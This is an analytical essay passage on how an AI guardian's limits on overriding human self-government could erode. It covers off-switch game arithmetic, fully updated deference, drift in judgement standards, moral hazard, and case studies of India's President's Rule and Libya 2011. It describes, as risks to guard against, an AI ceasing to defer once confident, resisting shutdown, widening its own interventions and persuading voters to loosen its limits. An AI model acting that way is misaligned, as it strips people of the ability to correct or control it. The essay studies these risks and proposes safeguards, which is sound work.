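But people make mistakes, and a robot that is certain of what they want does better by bypassing anyone who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

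The arithmetic is simple if the action has only two possible values, as in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an act is worth either +10 or −10, and the person who may veto it errs 5% of the time, blocking one good act in 20 and allowing one bad act in 20. Let *q* be the AI's confidence that the act is good. Acting at once is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10,

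and deferring is worth

0.95 × 10*q* − 0.05 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 0.5.

| Confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defers |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

The AI stops deferring when it is more than 95% sure it is right, because its chance of being wrong is then lower than the person's 5%. If the person erred only 1% of the time, the AI would defer until it was 99% sure. An AI that was less than 5% sure would drop the idea without asking anyone.

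In the region, this can happen without anyone changing a rule. An AI that is 60% sure what the voters would want on reflection asks them. After watching them for twenty years, it is 99% sure and stops asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with an imperfectly rational person, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves repeated play for later work, but an AI looking after a reserved domain would play the game every day.

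Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell is one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game. The hope was that an AI would let people correct it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But instead of deferring for ever, such an AI could do better by learning what people know from observing them and then acting by itself. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even now, because it expects to do more good later.

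Giving the AI questions it can never answer doesn't solve the problem. Once the AI has learned all it can, it will choose the action that does best on average across the remaining possibilities, much as a doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has will prescribe the drug that works best across both. People could help it only if they knew something it couldn't find out by watching or asking them.

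If the AI has learned correctly what people want, disobeying them may do them good by their own standards. But if its model of their values leaves something out, as in some of the simulations by Milli and colleagues, watching people for longer may only make it more certain of a wrong answer, and it will then stop listening to the people who could correct it.

### A standard that moves with the world

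The AI's idea of what counts as grave harm may also change, as people's ideas do. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some participants fewer blue ones. These participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The judgments of those who kept seeing the same proportion of blue dots didn't change.

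The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one, and making blue dots more common reversed it. The effect also appeared in moral judgements. In one study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have approved.

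Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning people may fail to notice their success because they judge each new problem against a world they have already improved. A guardian of the region could make this mistake after ending massacres and then confiscations. With nothing worse to compare it to, a rude newspaper column about the minority might start to look like persecution. The guardian would sincerely believe it was still applying the same rule.

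The effect doesn't always appear in people. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on categories that became rarer. The network did the opposite of what people do, putting ambiguous items in the category that had become common.

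Experiments on large language models have had mixed results. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models to judge code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier judgements that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The models shifted by about five percentage points on average towards the answer they had mostly been giving. Five earlier judgements had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was largest on questions the models were already uncertain about. If the same effect occurred in the region, an AI that had reported "no threat" all year would be slightly more likely to report it again, and might miss a real threat.

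*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found something closer to the human pattern, in which a purple dot looks bluer when there are few blue ones around. When models from the GPT and Llama families rated how relevant documents were to a search, they generally scored a document lower if it followed a highly relevant one and higher if it followed a less relevant one.

Other changes have no clear direction. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into different batches. When the models judged the harmfulness of comments or marked short answers, 11–22% of their decisions changed, but average accuracy hardly did. In four larger models, 6–15% changed. Someone who checked only the averages would conclude that the standard was steady, even though many people got a different verdict because of whose case came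 before theirs.

None of these language-model experiments made clear cases gradually rarer over hundreds of judgements, as Levari and colleagues did with people, so we don't know whether today's strongest models would widen a category in the same way. Even if they wouldn't do so on their own, they might learn to from us. If developers keep retraining an AI on what people currently call persecution, and people apply the word to more and more things as the worst kinds disappear, the AI will come to apply it more widely too.

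Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether an AI system's behavior has drifted or its developer has deliberately changed it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports a change in how often an OpenAI system flagged material about abortion. OpenAI had announced no change of policy, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause. OpenAI may have made the change deliberately without announcing it, or the system may be inconsistent about borderline material.

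### How people respond to a rescuer

People may take more risks if they know that somebody will save them. Suppose 1,000 people a year climb a dangerous mountain, and ten fall and die. An AI then starts rescuing nine out of ten people who fall. If four times as many people now make the climb, 40 will fall and four will die. That is still fewer deaths than before, and the number of climbers would have to rise tenfold to cancel out the benefit. But the AI now carries out 36 rescues a year instead of the nine it planned for, and each rescue adds to the case for closing the mountain.

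Economists call this moral hazard. The standard example is a driver with theft insurance who parks on a cheaper, less secure street. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Alan Kuperman (2008) applies the idea to massacres. He argues that most genocidal violence is a state's retaliation against a group after some of its members rebel. Most persecuted groups don't rebel, partly because it would be suicidal; in 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were fighting a substantial rebellion. The prospect of foreign help makes rebellion look less hopeless, but the help usually comes too late to prevent the retaliation, so some people die who would have lived if nobody had expected a rescue.

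Kuperman's main evidence is from Bosnia and Kosovo. Bosnia's Muslim leaders seceded from Yugoslavia in 1992, knowing that their forces were weak and that the Serbs would probably respond with great violence. They had twice accepted a plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons and then backed out. About 100,000 people died in the war that followed, and in 1995 the leaders accepted a partition similar to the one they had rejected. Several told Kuperman in interviews that they had planned from the start to win international support before seceding. In Kosovo, Albanians suffered much worse discrimination for most of the 1990s without a large rebellion, until militants launched one in 1998.

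Critics question both the theory and the evidence. One objection is that a government can foresee a rescue as well as the rebels can, so it should offer the minority better terms instead of starting a massacre that foreigners will punish. The prospect of rescue would then change the settlement rather than cause a war. Kuperman replies that the two sides may read the same threat differently, or that a government may fight one group to discourage others. Bílková (2012), in *Some Caution, Please*, thinks the concept fits insurance better than intervention, and would add the probability of genocidal violence to the theory. That probability matters because people who expect a massacre whatever they do aren't being reckless when they rebel.

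A refusal to intervene can also cause wars, because a government that expects no punishment has less reason to hold back. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) calls this "insufficient deterrence". In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) describe how the threat of intervention deters killers but also encourages rebels. Case studies of wars that did happen can't show how many massacres the threat prevented, and Kuperman grants that it may have prevented some. Larger studies also have trouble because, as Gibilisco and Montero point out in *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, it is hard to find out what people expected just before a war.

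The evidence makes it likely that some leaders in Bosnia counted on a rescue, but it doesn't show that the policy of rescuing people caused more deaths than it prevented.

A powerful AI could arrive in time to prevent most of the massacres that Kuperman fears, but its protection would still change how people bargain. If the region's minority knows that the AI will protect it from any attack, it can demand more from the assembly, which may give way on matters that have nothing to do with violence. The AI's threshold for intervening would then shape the region's politics even if the AI never overrode a vote.

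Harmless rescues may also encourage attacks. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* finds, in a mathematical model, that interventions make conflict more likely if they indiscriminately make war less destructive. An AI that destroys weapons without hurting anybody intervenes in this way. A militia that expects to lose only its rifles has little reason not to attack repeatedly.

Governments can also evade a threshold for intervention. Kuperman notes that some states keep their violence below the level they expect to provoke intervention and blame any killings on groups they claim not to control. If the AI responds by lowering its threshold, the assembly can adjust again. It might stop shooting people and cut off their water instead, then restore the water and close their schools. Each new threshold would be a reasonable response to the last evasion, but after enough of them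 the AI would be overseeing routine decisions such as school timetables.

*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* suggests that random intervention may be best, because people can exploit a rule they can predict. Randomness might unsettle an assembly that calculates when the AI will step in. But the AI would then sometimes let a massacre happen to stay unpredictable, and nobody could plan their life around its rules.

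People may also give up a reserved domain themselves, a piece at a time. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who says that organisations do best when they embrace the machines and end up "giving more of oneself to it", whatever they set out to do. If one region lets an AI write its budget and grows rich, its neighbours will be tempted to do the same. The limit on the AI would stay just as strict but would protect fewer decisions over time.

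### President's Rule in India

Since 1950, Article 356 of India's constitution has allowed the central government to take over a state when the state's government can't be carried on according to the constitution. Under this takeover, known as President's Rule, the central government dismisses the state's ministers and governs through an appointed governor, and the national parliament takes over the power to make the state's laws. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, hoped that the power would remain a "dead letter".

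By a widely cited count, India's central governments imposed President's rule, which lets them take over a state when constitutional government there breaks down, 100 times between 1950 and 1994. Many of these cases had little to do with such a breakdown. After the Janata coalition won the 1977 national election, it dismissed nine state governments run by the defeated Congress party. Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine state governments run by its opponents. Both argued that the national result showed these governments had lost the people's confidence, but the constitution sets a very different test.

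In 1989 the central government dismissed S. R. Bommai, chief minister of Karnataka, after a report that he had lost his majority. He had asked to prove his majority by a vote in the assembly, but the governor refused. In *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could review the grounds for President's Rule and restore a government that had been wrongly dismissed. The judges said that a majority should be tested on the floor of the assembly. They also ruled that the central government couldn't dissolve an assembly until both houses of parliament had approved President's Rule.

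Governments used the power 29 times between 1995 and 2021, or about once a year. The judgment probably contributed to the decline. In 2016 the courts helped return dismissed governments to office in Uttarakhand and Arunachal Pradesh. But national politics had also changed. For most of the 25 years after 1989, India had coalition governments that depended on regional parties, which did not want state governments dismissed. In 1997 the president also sent back a cabinet request to take over Uttar Pradesh, and the cabinet dropped it. The decline therefore shows that a limit can recover after decades of abuse, but not that a court can restore it alone.

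Even a restored limit may not produce overrides at the right time. President's Rule had been too easy to use against opponents, but in the state of Manipur it came too late for most victims of ethnic violence. The violence broke out in May 2023 and eventually killed more than 250 people. The central government, whose own party ran the state, imposed President's Rule only in February 2025, after the chief minister had resigned.

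A value-aligned AI has no party to favour, so it wouldn't repeat the dismissals of 1977 and 1980. But it could still make the mistake in the reasoning behind them, which was to guess what the voters now wanted instead of testing whether a government could function.

### Libya in 2011

The intervention in Libya widened much faster. On 17 March 2011, with Muammar Gaddafi's forces approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation. New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the operation "more preventive than reactive", because it responded to a predicted massacre, before there had been one on the scale that would traditionally justify intervention.

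In April 2011 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing his forces as the rebels advanced. Tripoli fell in August, rebels killed Gaddafi in October, and NATO ended its mission eleven days later. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

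The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a brief on a later article by Kuperman, goes further. It argues that Gaddafi did not target civilians, that NATO mainly sought to overthrow him, and that the intervention made the war last about six times as long. But a UN commission of inquiry found in 2012 that his forces had committed crimes against humanity. The war's length without NATO is also uncertain, since nobody knows what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi.

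The aims could widen without anybody lying about them. Gaddafi's army could attack civilians as long as he was in power, so protecting them seemed to require removing him. A benevolent AI could reason the same way in the region, where the militias will remain a danger until the assembly changes, and the assembly won't change until the voters do.

### What might hold a limit in place

Fixed rules offer some protection against an AI gradually intervening more because of harms it foresees. If the AI may use force only after an armed group has attacked somebody, it can't rewrite a budget because of what might happen in ten years. Rules based on things people can count, such as deaths or closed roads, also leave less room for the standard to change than rules based on words like "threat" or "persecution". Under such rules, the AI must sometimes wait until there are victims before it acts. Proposed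 reforms to humanitarian intervention involve a similar tradeoff. The LBJ School at the University of Texas published one that would rule out helping rebels on humanitarian grounds unless the state has targeted civilians. This would also make it less useful to start a rebellion in the hope of rescue.

Even when a rule's wording is fixed, someone needs to check how the AI applies it. When people approve the AI's threshold, they could archive 1,000 decisions it has judged, then have it judge the same decisions again every year. Suppose it favoured overriding 30 of them at first and now favours overriding 48. If rewording the cases changes about five verdicts, the other changes are probably drift. The AI should judge each case in a fresh conversation, as Temkit recommends, so that earlier verdicts don't affect later ones. The test would fail if the AI recognised the old cases and repeated its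 old answers, so the archive would have to stay secret and include disguised cases.

Corrections help people keep a standard. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment, testing each participant both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When blue dots became rare, participants widened the category "blue" without feedback but narrowed it with feedback. Feedback may therefore replace one kind of drift with another, and a guardian told about every false alarm might start to miss real massacres. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first practised with feedback didn't widen the category after the feedback stopped.

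The researchers knew the colour of each dot because they had chosen it, but after an override nobody knows whether the massacre would have happened. Outside reviewers can still judge whether the evidence met the agreed standard at the time, as India's courts now do. But they need to act quickly. In 2005 the Supreme Court found that Bihar's assembly had been dissolved unconstitutionally, yet let the election for a new one go ahead. Reviewers' standards may also shift along with the AI's if they live in the same safe world and rely on it for information, and they would never see the early measures that nobody noticed.

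An intervention with an expiry date ends unless somebody decides to extend it. India's President's Rule lapses after two months unless parliament approves it, must be renewed by parliament every six months, and normally can't last longer than three years. Parliament still extended the takeover of Punjab to nearly five years by amending the constitution, but its members had to vote for that in public. The Security Council's resolution on Libya had no end date. NATO set its own 90-day periods and extended them twice, which is a much weaker check because the people fighting the war also decided whether to continue it.

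An AI that decided whether to renew its own powers would be in NATO's position. It would be better if its machines stopped working on a fixed date unless people outside its control restarted them. As with revoking the AI's power, a wider group of regions would have to decide whether to restart them, not the region's own majority. The AI would also need to hand over gradually, because a village that has relied on the AI's guards for five years can't replace them overnight.

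These devices all depend on the AI being unable or unwilling to bypass them. It would help if the AI valued the limit for its own sake. In the off-switch example, an AI that is completely certain gets 10 by acting and 9.5 by deferring, so it will still defer if it counts acting without permission as a loss of more than 0.5. In general, if the act is worth *V* and people err with probability *ε*, an AI that is completely certain defers as long as that loss exceeds *εV*.

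| Value of the act (*V*) | How often people err (*ε*) | Loss needed to keep a certain AI deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | more than 0.5 |
| 10 | 1% | more than 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | more than 50 |
| 1,000 | 1% | more than 10 |

This fixes the weakness that Yudkowsky identified, since the AI no longer defers only in order to learn. A modest respect for people's decisions is enough in everyday matters, however much the AI knows, and it is enough in more matters if people decide well. When lives are at stake, the AI needs to value the limit highly or treat it as a side constraint that it won't trade against anything. It would then also have a reason to welcome audits, because drift would threaten something it cares about.

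But if the AI keeps asking people how much self-government matters to them, the answer may fall as they get used to its help. Grandparents who fought for their assembly might put the loss at 50, while grandchildren who have never seen a vote make a difference might put it at 5. The AI would then override more often, and the next generation would care even less, even though the AI was doing what people said they wanted at each step.

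### When a limit ought to change

Freezing the meaning of the limit would prevent drift, but it would also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. Suppose an AI had agreed in 1800 to leave family life to families. Most lawmakers then thought that a husband's authority over his wife was a private matter, and English courts did not fully accept that a man could be guilty of raping his wife until 1991. An AI that kept to the original meaning would still leave wives unprotected. But if the AI had adopted a moral view that was ahead of its time, its founders could not have distinguished that from drift.

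The United States Constitution contained a frozen limit of this kind. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause before the same date, so nobody who changed their mind, including the founders, could lift the limit early. The clause did expire, and Congress banned the trade from January 1, 1808, the first day it could.

New technology can make an old limit dangerous even if the people who set it made no moral mistake. An AI might promise not to interfere with people's hobbies when nobody can build a virus at home. Once somebody can, a hobby might kill millions of strangers, and few of the people who asked for the promise would want the AI to keep it.

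Drift is change that nobody decided on, so the remedy is to have people decide on any change. They could require a slow public procedure to change the limit, such as two votes five years apart, and the AI would follow the old wording until the second vote. That would give people time to notice if they were acting in a panic. It would be too slow for the virus, so they might also allow an exception that lapsed after a month. Any change that weakened the minority's protection should need the minority's agreement, or the majority could vote the protection away before using its militias.

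The AI would know things the voters needed to hear, for example that the virus had become easy to build, and it would be foolish to forbid the AI to tell them. But it would also be the most persuasive participant in a debate about its own powers. If it was sure the limit should be looser, it might be able to win both votes just by repeating a few well-chosen facts for five years.
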